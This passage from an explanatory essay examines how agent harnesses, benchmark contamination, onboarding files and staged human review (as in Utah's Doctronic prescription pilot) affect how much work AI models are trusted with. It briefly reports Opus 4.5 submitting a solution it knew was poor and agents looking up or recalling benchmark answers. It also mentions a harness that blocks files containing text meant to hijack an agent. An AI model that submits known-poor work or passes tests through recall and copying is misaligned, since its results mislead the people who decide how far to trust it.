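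Some failures suggest that the products were suited to a different situation. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several other runs, it used most of its limited queries in a script that never printed the answers.

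The test has other limits. METR adapted the two products only roughly, and thought extra prompting might have helped moderately. It also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may work better in Codex, though METR doubted that switching would more than double the horizon. Most importantly, people normally interact with Claude Code and Codex as they work, while METR's tasks involved no human input.

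Even so, the result counts against Gary Marcus's claim that Claude Code is good because of the conventional program around the model. On long unsupervised tasks, a simple loop did equally well. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) also provides evidence against it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. But Opus took about nine and a half minutes per task in mini-SWE-agent and just over two in Claude Code, where it also cost about a third as much. The savings in time and money may matter more to a customer than a three-point difference in score.

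Other harnesses sometimes do better than simple loops. On Terminal-Bench, Guo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's scores ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in a harness called Meta-Harness. An 18-point gap is hard to dismiss, even though teams submitted those results separately.

These scores don't measure how a harness helps the person using it. People may hand over larger jobs if the harness shows each change clearly, requires approval before running risky commands and makes mistakes easy to undo, even if it doesn't help the model resolve more issues.

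### Contamination and saturation

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% on it with the mini-SWE-agent harness, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores in February.

OpenAI gave two reasons, the first of which was faulty tests. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests call a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The second reason was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. Given a short hint from one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix almost exactly. All the leading models OpenAI tested could recall such details for at least some problems.

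The top scores look suspiciously high. OpenAI considered about 82 of the 500 problems "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve as written because of these flaws. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, which means it failed only 15 problems and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Perhaps the reviewers were too strict, or newer models are better at guessing what a project's developers would have done. Another obvious explanation is that the model remembered the original fixes.

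OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but it had similar problems. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Agents also looked up answers. When Dan and colleagues blocked access to the code-hosting site GitHub, one model solved only 237 of the 351 tasks whose solutions it had copied from there. Their revised version repairs or removes 480 of the 731 tasks and blocks internet access. Claude Opus 5 still resolved 99.4% of the remaining tasks, but blocking the internet doesn't prevent a model from recalling a fix it saw in training.

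Contamination can exaggerate the gap between old and new models, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the published fixes. It distorts comparisons between harnesses less when the model stays the same, because the model has memorised the same material whichever harness it runs in.

### Old models in newer harnesses

The most direct way to test whether older models already had the ability is to run one in a modern harness. Few people have tried this.

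GPT-4o, from 2024, comes closest. *UTBoost* (2025), a study of SWE-bench's tests, reports that it scored 18.3% on the benchmark's Lite subset in SWE-agent. It resolved 49% in the best of Hao and colleagues' five harnesses, so better software more than doubled its score. Pooling the results from all five harnesses raises its score only to 61%.

A more recent version of SWE-agent helped much less. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench*, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 27.2% in the 2025 SWE-agent harness, compared with 23.2% in Guo and colleagues' table. In the same harness, GPT-4.1 scored 47.4% and o3 scored 49.8%, so the harness can't explain why the newer models resolved so many more issues.

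Over the following year the models improved again while the harness stayed simple. In Vals AI's tests with mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 scored 69.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%. Contamination may account for part of that increase, but scores rose similarly on Terminal-Bench, which uses different tasks. GPT-5's scores there ranged from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex, and GPT-5.5 reached 82.2% in Codex. The best harness therefore raised GPT-5's score by about 16 points, but GPT-5 remained more than 30 points below GPT-5.5.

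These results rule out the strong claim for GPT-4o and GPT-5, at least on tasks like these, but they are consistent with a weaker one. Someone who judged GPT-4 Turbo by its 1.3% score with retrieval would have badly underestimated it, and would have been right to give it more work once SWE-agent existed.

Nobody seems to have published the same test for GPT-3, and it would be hard to run because GPT-3's context window held only 2,048 tokens. That is a quarter of the size that proved too small for Llama 3, and a single 100-line view of a file might fill half the window. A harness could give GPT-3 smaller pieces, but it would then have to select the relevant ones, which is much of the work of fixing a bug.

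## Research and web tasks: the same model in different harnesses

Strong models scored about the same on programming benchmarks in any good harness. Scores differ much more between harnesses on web browsing and scientific work, which is the strongest evidence that the software around a model matters.

### A leaderboard that varies the harness

Most leaderboards either run every model in one harness or let each team use its own. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) instead tested models, harnesses and benchmarks together. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering web browsing, science, programming and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. Their testing software accepts any harness through the same small interface and records the cost of each run.

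Most of the harnesses came from earlier research and suit a single benchmark. CORE-Agent, for example, has prompts written for reproducing the results of scientific papers. On some benchmarks the team also ran a generalist harness, which used the same prompts and tools on each. With the same model, CORE-Agent beat the generalist harness in 9 of 12 comparisons, and a specialised programming harness beat it in 11 of 12. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

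The best harness sometimes depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, where agents operate real websites, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 to run and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, though their accuracies were within two points of each other. Kapoor and colleagues present this ninefold cost difference as an effect of the harness, but the model changed too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from each.

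Some harness effects are malfunctions, and fixing them raises a model's score without improving its reasoning. On three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. In another case, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if agents found no answer, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

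### Comparing models and harnesses at the same price

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, used the Leaderboard's data on 18 models to ask whether the model or the harness explained more of the variation in scores. Claude Opus did the analysis under their direction.

They first converted each accuracy *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a point gained near the top of the scale often reflects a larger improvement than one in the middle. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 on the new scale, and going from 94% to 95% adds 0.19. They then predicted the converted score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the run's cost, which explained about 52% of the variation after a correction for the number of terms in the regression. Next they measured how much the prediction improved when they added a term for each model, and how much it improved when they added a term for each harness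 instead. The harness terms explained more than the model terms, and including both in either order gave similar results.

The comparison favours harnesses because most of them ran on only one benchmark. The regression has a single term for each model across all its benchmarks, so if a model is good at science and bad at browsing, its term can reflect only its average performance. A specialised harness has a term that only has to fit the results on one benchmark.

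Holding cost fixed also means that the regression treats part of the models' contribution as an effect of cost, because the cost of a run depends heavily on which model it uses. When the Leaderboard's team ran its tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. The result is therefore most useful to a buyer who wants the most accuracy for a fixed budget. It doesn't establish that harnesses contribute more than models to what a system can do.

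The results also depend on the baseline, which in most comparisons was the Leaderboard's generalist harness, where a model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many harnesses would have looked far better against a baseline with no tools. They also warn that specialised harnesses may suit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere. All 18 models are recent, and a wider range would probably have given the model terms a larger share. The data also can't show what a modern harness would do for GPT-3.

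On CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark for reproducing scientific papers, some specialised harnesses matched the generalist harness's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. The researchers estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching harnesses in these cases would cut the price as much as two years of progress. However, they took the hundredfold figure from curves showing the best accuracy available at each price in each harness, so the two points compared may come from different models. The figure also describes the strongest cases rather than a typical one.

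### Rankings that change with the harness

A better harness may not help every model. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, a specialised harness consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, which tests general-assistant tasks, a specialised research harness improved some models and made others worse. A model that beat another in one GAIA harness had only a 58% chance of beating it in the other.

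Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this problem on 22 benchmarks, nine of them from a larger version of the Leaderboard. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored at least 0.93 on every benchmark. Rankings of models alone, meant to hold for any similar harness, scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

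Testing on more tasks hardly helps. Let *m* be the variance due to lasting differences between models, *k* the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and *h* the number of harnesses tested. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is:

*m* / (*m* + *k*/*h*)

If *m* and *k* are equal, the highest possible score is 0.5 for a ranking from one harness and 0.8 for a ranking from four. A harness that raises every model's score equally doesn't affect the result, because it leaves the order unchanged. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would improve their benchmarks' model rankings by at most 0.10. These estimates are rough because the Leaderboard has only two or three harnesses per benchmark, and on one programming benchmark only one model ran in both.

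### Five models in three harnesses

A controlled experiment avoids many of these problems. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions and then ran five models in three harnesses on the same questions, with three attempts at each question.

The first harness was ReAct, the simple loop that METR also used. In the second harness, one copy of the model planned, another acted, and a third judged the answer and could send it back. In the third harness, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools and then carried it out in a new conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 86 questions at GAIA's second difficulty level, excluding attempts that failed because of a software bug.

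| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and judge | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

Opus's score varied by 28 points across harnesses. It ranked last of the three flagship models in ReAct and first in the harness with a judge. Among these three, the choice of harness often affected the score more than the choice of model. However, replacing GPT-5.5 with Haiku lowered the score by 27 to 57 points, depending on the harness.

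Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The Claude models fit this prediction on the easier first level, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. They did not fit it on the second level, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

Opus's 28-point gap is less convincing because of a bug that affected only Claude models and hit Opus far more in the two more elaborate harnesses than in ReAct. The 28-point figure leaves out the attempts that failed. If they count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points and Opus no longer comes first in any harness. Leaving them out may inflate Opus's scores, because the bug could occur after the software had dropped earlier web addresses from a long conversation, and so may have hit the harder questions more often.

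The harnesses also had different tools, with a web browser in ReAct and a search tool and text editor in the other two. Tools are part of a harness, so the 28-point difference is still a harness effect, but planning or judging may not have caused it. Between the two harnesses with identical tools, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, the pattern Starace predicted. Gemini's gap was 11 points, so the pattern doesn't clearly hold for other companies' models.

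Starace had also intended to let the models reason at length before answering, but switched this off to save money. With it off, a separate planning step may have helped more than it would in ordinary use, because reasoning models do much of their own planning.

Gemini with a written plan was the most accurate combination on the harder questions and the cheapest, at 23 cents per correct answer. Sonnet with a judge cost $1.20 per correct answer, partly because the bug wasted money.

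### Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

In late 2025 the Leaderboard's team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. Each task provides the code and data from a scientific paper, and the agent has to set up the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the CORE-Agent harness. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code.

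Sayash Kapoor, a lead author on the Leaderboard's paper, confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). With Claude Code, the same model's score rose from 42% to 78%. Carlini had also found grading errors, and correcting them raised the score to 95%. The fair comparison of the harnesses is between 42% and 78%, because both scores used the old grading.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
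|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The two Opus models' scores are the clearest example in this field of model and harness upgrades that help only in combination. Starting from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, upgrading only the model lowers the score by 9 points, and upgrading only the harness lowers it by almost 10. Upgrading both raises it by 27. Because each upgrade lowers the score on its own, there is no sensible way to divide the 27-point gain between them.

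The choice of software also affected how much work a user could reasonably hand over. Someone who tried Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent would have seen it fail more than half the time and had good reason to check everything. A week later, the same person could reasonably have given the same model much more of this work in Claude Code. This supports the weak form of the view that factors other than ability explain added responsibility, since the software changed how much it was sensible to delegate without a new model release. It doesn't support the strong form, because the same software didn't improve Opus 4.1's results.

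Kapoor was unsure of the cause and offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Sonnet 4 also gained 14 points in Claude Code, so tuning specific to the 4.5 models can't be the whole explanation. METR found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct. This points towards the second hypothesis, because it suggests that CORE-Agent was unusually bad for this model rather than that Claude Code was unusually good.

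### A study in which the harness hardly mattered

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion from Gundlach and colleagues. The researchers used a testing framework called Corral to run GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in two harnesses on tasks from eight scientific fields. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution.

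The researchers measured each language model's ability separately, with questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each field required. They used a statistical model to predict success from these abilities, the harness, the task and how detailed the tool descriptions were. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the field and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

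The 1.5% reflects how similar the two harnesses were. Both ran a simple loop with identical tools, but in one the model wrote its tool requests as ordinary text, and in the other it used the API's structured format. The models, by contrast, differed greatly in ability. The study is good evidence that the format of a tool request matters little, but it couldn't detect the effect of better tools or a different plan of work.

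In a second experiment on Corral, Ríos-García and colleagues started some runs partway through, with steps from an earlier successful attempt already completed. This is far more help than an ordinary harness provides. On tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, one or two completed steps improved results. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, the models improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. In 68% of the runs examined, agents also ignored evidence they had gathered. These results suggest that a harness can supply a missing procedure much more easily than judgement.

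### Procedures the model could have written itself

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, October 2026) tested how much a strong model still gains from a procedure supplied by someone else. The main benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score, out of 100, depends on the levels completed and how few actions they took compared with a reference.

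All four harnesses used Codex. The baseline told the agent to keep working until it finished. A second version told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure, but no person read these reports, and a script reminded the agent of its goal and told it to carry on. A third version added a script that restarted the game after a loss, which the agent could already do. The fourth was a harness designed for ARC-AGI-3, which organised the records by level and attempt and required the agent to keep a written account of how the game worked.

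| Model and reasoning setting | Baseline | Stop and report | With automatic restart | Designed for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The specialised harness contained no extra rules or solutions. The general agent had the same information, and its instructions allowed it to reorganise its records as it liked. The difference therefore seems to come from elicitation, since the model could carry out a useful procedure but didn't reliably do so on its own.

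At the extra-high setting, moving GPT-5.5 from the baseline to the specialised harness gained about as much as replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the specialised harness used nearly four times as much computation as GPT-5.6 Sol. In every row, the higher-scoring harnesses also cost more. Rodionov couldn't tell how much of the gain came from better procedures and how much from extra work.

Whether the stronger model relied less on the harness depends partly on how the gain is measured. The specialised harness added 26 points in the first row and only 8 in the last, but it removed 35% of the shortfall from a perfect score in the first row and 79% in the last. Someone who needs a nearly faultless system might value the improvement in the last row more.

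The short instruction to stop and report also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but it made little difference on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks.

### Harness gains measured in training computation

Before these studies, researchers usually expressed the value of a harness as its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training computation to get the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues used this measure in 2023 to compare many ways of improving a model after pretraining.

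Suppose a benchmark score rises by *b* points each time training computation increases tenfold, and a harness adds *d* points. The harness's compute-equivalent gain is 10 to the power *d*/*b*. If *b* is 10 and *d* is 15, the gain is about 32, so the harness raises the score about as much as using 32 times the training computation would. Gundlach and colleagues report that Davidson's team found gains of 10 to 100 for some techniques, and about 10 for LATS, a harness that searches through possible sequences of actions.

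The measure expressed the gains from software and from scale in the same unit, which was useful when people mostly improved models by training larger ones. It is less useful for the systems of 2026, because harnesses have become much more complex and much of the recent improvement in models has come from reinforcement learning. Extra pretraining is therefore no longer the obvious alternative to a better harness. On many agent tasks, no amount of training can replace the harness, since a model without tools can't run a paper's code.

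The measure also works best when a technique affects every model similarly. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code would have a gain below 1 for Opus 4.1, because it lowered that model's score, and a very large gain for Opus 4.5. Averaging the two gains would not accurately describe its effect on either model.

### Why other comparisons find little difference

Many of the large effects come from comparisons with a poor baseline. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Leaderboard result in which GPT-5 resolved 46% of a small set of SWE-bench issues in SWE-agent and 12% in the generalist harness. Yet GPT-5 scored 69% on the larger set in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The generalist harness evidently limited GPT-5's performance, so switching away from it produced a large gain. METR found no significant difference between harnesses that already worked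 well.

Cost explains some of the rest. METR gave its agents generous token limits, so a wasteful harness could score as well as an efficient one. Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, which penalizes waste. Two harnesses can therefore score the same in METR's analysis but very differently in Gundlach's.

The harness's effect also depends on the task. For programming, even a minimal harness with a plain command line gives a model most of what it needs. On the web, the model depends on how the harness finds and presents pages. At the extreme, the harness can do nearly all the work itself. In Jung and Son (2026), *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, a conventional planning program won 74% of 54 games of a version of Battleship without calling a language model. The reasoning model gpt-5-mini, playing without that program, won 78%. A gain that comes from such a program isn't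 evidence of hidden ability in the model.

Finally, results depend on how much the models differ in ability. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model, but only for long tasks and models of similar ability. The three flagship models Starace tested are fairly similar in ability, while the three Corral tested are not.

### Training a model inside its harness

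If companies train models inside their own harnesses, model and harness become harder to separate. Reinforcement learning in a harness strengthens habits that suit that harness, such as using its tools, writing edits in its format and relying on its way of shortening old output. Some of these habits may be useless or harmful in another harness.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, improving both in ways that outsiders could not easily copy. They say their data can't establish that this has happened. Kapoor similarly says that companies building products on other firms' models may have to rework their harnesses with each release, while the model's developer can train the model to fit its own harness.

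The evidence for a large advantage is mixed. Opus 4.5's result on CORE-Bench fits the idea, but METR's tests of the same model in the same harness don't. A more direct test would run other companies' models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench. If they improved as much as Opus 4.5 did, the cause would be the design of the harness or the weakness of CORE-Agent. If only recent Claude models improved, joint training would be a much better explanation, and part of the apparent harness effect would come from the model's weights.

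## Treating a model like a new employee

A model can have a good harness and still have no information about the organisation it works for. New employees start in the same position, so people often compare deploying a model to onboarding, when an employee learns the job and is gradually given more responsibility. The comparison appeals to people who think ability does little to explain why models are given more responsibility, because new employees are given more to do without becoming more intelligent.

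### From intern to coworker

In 2023, the management professor Ethan Mollick advised people to treat chatbots as interns. *On-boarding your AI Intern*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, describes them as fast and willing but inclined to make things up. He sorted tasks partly by how much of the result a person checks. He recommended that people keep some tasks for themselves, do others jointly with the model, delegate tedious, unimportant ones but review the results, and leave very few entirely to the model. His own practice was already looser, since he often ran Python programs that a model had written even though he knew no Python.

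Mollick thought it took at least five to ten hours of real work with a model to learn what it could do. The model's weights don't change during those hours, so in this part of onboarding the employer gets to know the employee. He also told readers they were using the worst AI they would ever use, and should watch for tasks they could hand over later.

Mollick soon replaced the intern analogy because the models had improved. In November 2024, he wrote that recent models such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o were probably better than any intern, and that the intern comparison led people to use them too narrowly (quoted in Willison, 2024). He suggested thinking of a model as a patient new coworker of uncertain ability who forgets everything between conversations.

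Other people use employees as the standard for models to meet. Willison's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* quotes Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asking when anyone would prefer an agent such as Claude or Codex to one of their own employees. Karpathy said in 2025 that agents could not yet do an employee's work.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the analogy to explain AI progress. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) compares GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or talked to the team. Such a person is little use on the first day but quite useful a month later. Aschenbrenner calls removing such obstacles *unhobbling*. Examples include chain-of-thought prompting, preference training, tools, longer context windows and better harnesses, so the term means much the same as Cotra and Piper's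 "schlep".

Aschenbrenner cites METR's tests of GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks. The base model completed 5% of them, GPT-4 as released completed 20%, and GPT-4 with later post-training, tools and harnesses completed nearly 40%. All three versions used the same base model, so raw ability, in the narrow sense, had not changed.

Aschenbrenner does not, however, attribute most progress to unhobbling. He estimates that growth in computation and better algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, together equivalent to multiplying training computation by ten every year, and that unhobbling adds to this. He therefore supports only the weak claim that factors other than ability partly explain why models are given more responsibility, since he expected models to become useful colleagues through both onboarding and greater ability.

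### Context, skill and evidence

During onboarding, a new employee gains context and skill, and the employer gains evidence of the employee's reliability. Suppose the shop with the faulty invoices hires a programmer. In the first month, colleagues explain that schools pay no tax and that one large customer needs the old invoice format. The programmer could have used this context on the first day. The programmer also becomes quicker at tracing faults through the shop's tangled code, a skill that nobody has written down. Meanwhile, the owner sees 50 fixes go live without a complaint and stops checking each one. This evidence of reliability changes the owner's behaviour even if the programmer has learned nothing.

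A model can get context from documents or from notes that the harness saves between sessions. It usually needs further training to acquire a skill, although a written procedure may partly replace that training. Users get evidence about a model from its track record, which may be why some Claude Code users allow more autonomy between model releases.

If a company gives a model more work only because it has seen more evidence of how the model performs, trust has grown while ability stayed the same. If the company first gives the model its documents, it has improved the model's performance through elicitation. If it retrains the model, it has changed the model's ability in the broad sense. The phrase "got the job after onboarding" could describe any of these.

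### Testing the handbook

Programmers usually put instructions and background in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the model's context. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes such files as an agent's long-term memory, because developers don't have to repeat the same rules in every session. One bioinformatics project's file had just 21 lines on running commands, code style and directory layout.

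Harnesses handle these files differently. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven systems, some load an additional file only when the agent opens the part of the project that the file covers. One harness, Hermes, scans each file for text that could hijack the agent and blocks the whole file if it finds any, which few employers need to do with a staff handbook.

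*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), the main controlled test of whether the files help, found almost no effect. It gave coding agents the same tasks with and without a file. The tasks were the 300 in SWE-bench Lite and 138 new ones from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written their own files. On the new tasks, each agent worked once with no file, once with a model-generated file, and once with the developers' file. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with a smaller GPT-5.1 model, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter model. The table shows average changes compared with having no file.

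| File and tasks | Success rate, in points | *p*-value | Extra steps per task | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's file, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 | 0.87 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Model's file, new tasks | −2.0 | 0.37 | 3.9 | 23% |
| Developers' file, new tasks | +2.4 | 0.21 | 3.3 | 19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant. The result for the developers' files is consistent with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six, so the test rules out a large benefit but not a small one. However, the success rate was significantly higher with the developers' files than with the models' files.

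The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains the extra cost. But the overviews in most files did not help agents find the relevant code any sooner. A strong agent can quickly search a project itself, so it learns little from a description of the directories.

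The design probably understates what onboarding documents can do. Many of the original issues were vague, so the researchers had a model rewrite each one in detail and specify the expected behaviour. An agent given this description already has much of the context a colleague would normally supply. The score also depends only on whether the code passes tests. An agent that follows the team's conventions because of a file may produce work that is quicker to review, even if its success rate doesn't change.

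Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested different ways of giving an agent the context file's information. One condition put the whole file in the agent's context, while another gave it a hint that it could look things up in a set of wiki pages. Khatri removed the original file from the project so that the agent could not find the same information another way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists this study and the one by Gloaguen and colleagues under null or conflicting results. Khatri also mentions a third study, which reported that context files made Codex agents more efficient, so even the extra cost may depend on the setup.

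Files of this kind mostly contain facts and rules. Developers can also write *skills*, which are instructions for a particular kind of job. The gains from Rodionov's puzzle-game harness suggest that procedures can matter more than facts. But a written skill might achieve less, because that harness enforced its procedure and used more computation. Skills may also do little for work that requires forming and testing hypotheses. Even completed steps gave little help to the models Ríos-García and colleagues tested on such work.

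### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues in a June 2025 essay that a written skill is also a poor substitute for practice. He compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who must play from the notes without practice. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became, but Patel argues that users have no other way to teach language models.

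Patel based the argument on more than 100 hours of building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips for social media and help write essays. He rated models at five out of ten on these tasks, and nothing he did made them improve as his human editors had. Models did learn his style within a session, so after he had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay, their suggestions for the next one could be good. But they had lost this understanding by the end of the session.

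Patel argues that a model that can't build up context lacks a fundamental capability, and that employers are right to give it less responsibility. He rejects the idea that large companies hold models back because their managers are too conservative. He predicted that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had argued on the podcast that even if progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years by collecting data on each kind of task. They disagree about whether retraining a model for a job can replace learning on the job.

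One possible solution is to keep a much longer record of the work in the model's context. Claude Code does something like this by summarizing a long session and continuing from the summary. Patel found that Claude Code then often undid an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected this problem to be worse outside programming, where less of the important information is written down.

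In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler replied that the limits Patel described exist only for people who don't make full use of the technology, and that 100 hours of tinkering was not enough. More practice would probably have improved Patel's results by teaching him to use the model better, but the model would still begin every session with the same weights.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a stronger objection in a comment on the essay. He argued that people probably learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning can do much the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but he considered these differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He thought fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's transcripts, though no company offered this as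 an easy feature.

Greenblatt also pointed out that models in 2025 could not match programmers who had only three hours for a task. A person learns little about a job in three hours, so an inability to learn on the job could hardly explain the shortfall. The models fell short because they were poor agents or got confused.

METR's later results support Greenblatt on this point, since time horizons kept growing on tasks designed for newcomers. Models can therefore take on much longer jobs even though they always remain newcomers. Patel may still be right about work such as video editing, where much of an employee's value comes from having learned one employer's taste.

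Whether models will learn as people do depends on progress in *continual learning*, or improving from experience after deployment. In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 a model could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. A co-author of the AI 2027 forecast replied in a comment with even odds by the end of 2028, and expected crude versions first, in which companies retrain a model on data from its work every week and eventually every day. In December 2025, Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected a company to release something it called continual learning in 2026. He compared it to GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which was real but took years to improve. He thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

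### Utah's prescription pilot

Employers also supervise new hires for a period to find out how reliable they are. Utah has designed a similar period for an AI system from Doctronic, a company that lets patients renew prescriptions online. The rules are in the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

Patients first prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle of their current medicine. The system compares this with the latest prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and passes the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule differs. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the patient has had the right blood tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends the pharmacy one for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new treatment or change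 an existing one. The list of 191 permitted drugs leaves out injections, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state also excludes controlled substances.

Like Shapiro's levels, the phases of the pilot depend on what people check. The table draws on the agreement and on summaries by Healthesystems and Fierce Healthcare.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors do |
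|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Review every decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Check a random sample |

Published accounts disagree about some of these rules. The agreement requires doctors to review the first 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) say the requirement covers the first 250 cases in each class of drugs. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

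The service opened in January 2026. It had not reached the stage of renewing prescriptions autonomously, although TechTarget described it that way. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in Phase 1 after seven months. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to company data reported by Nonalgorithmic. These figures fit a limit of 250 per drug class better than one of 250 patients overall, since fewer than 600 renewals spread over several classes would leave most classes below 250. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* page dates the 12-month agreement from October 2025, and Nonalgorithmic described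 the service as still running in November 2026.

### What 250 reviewed cases can show

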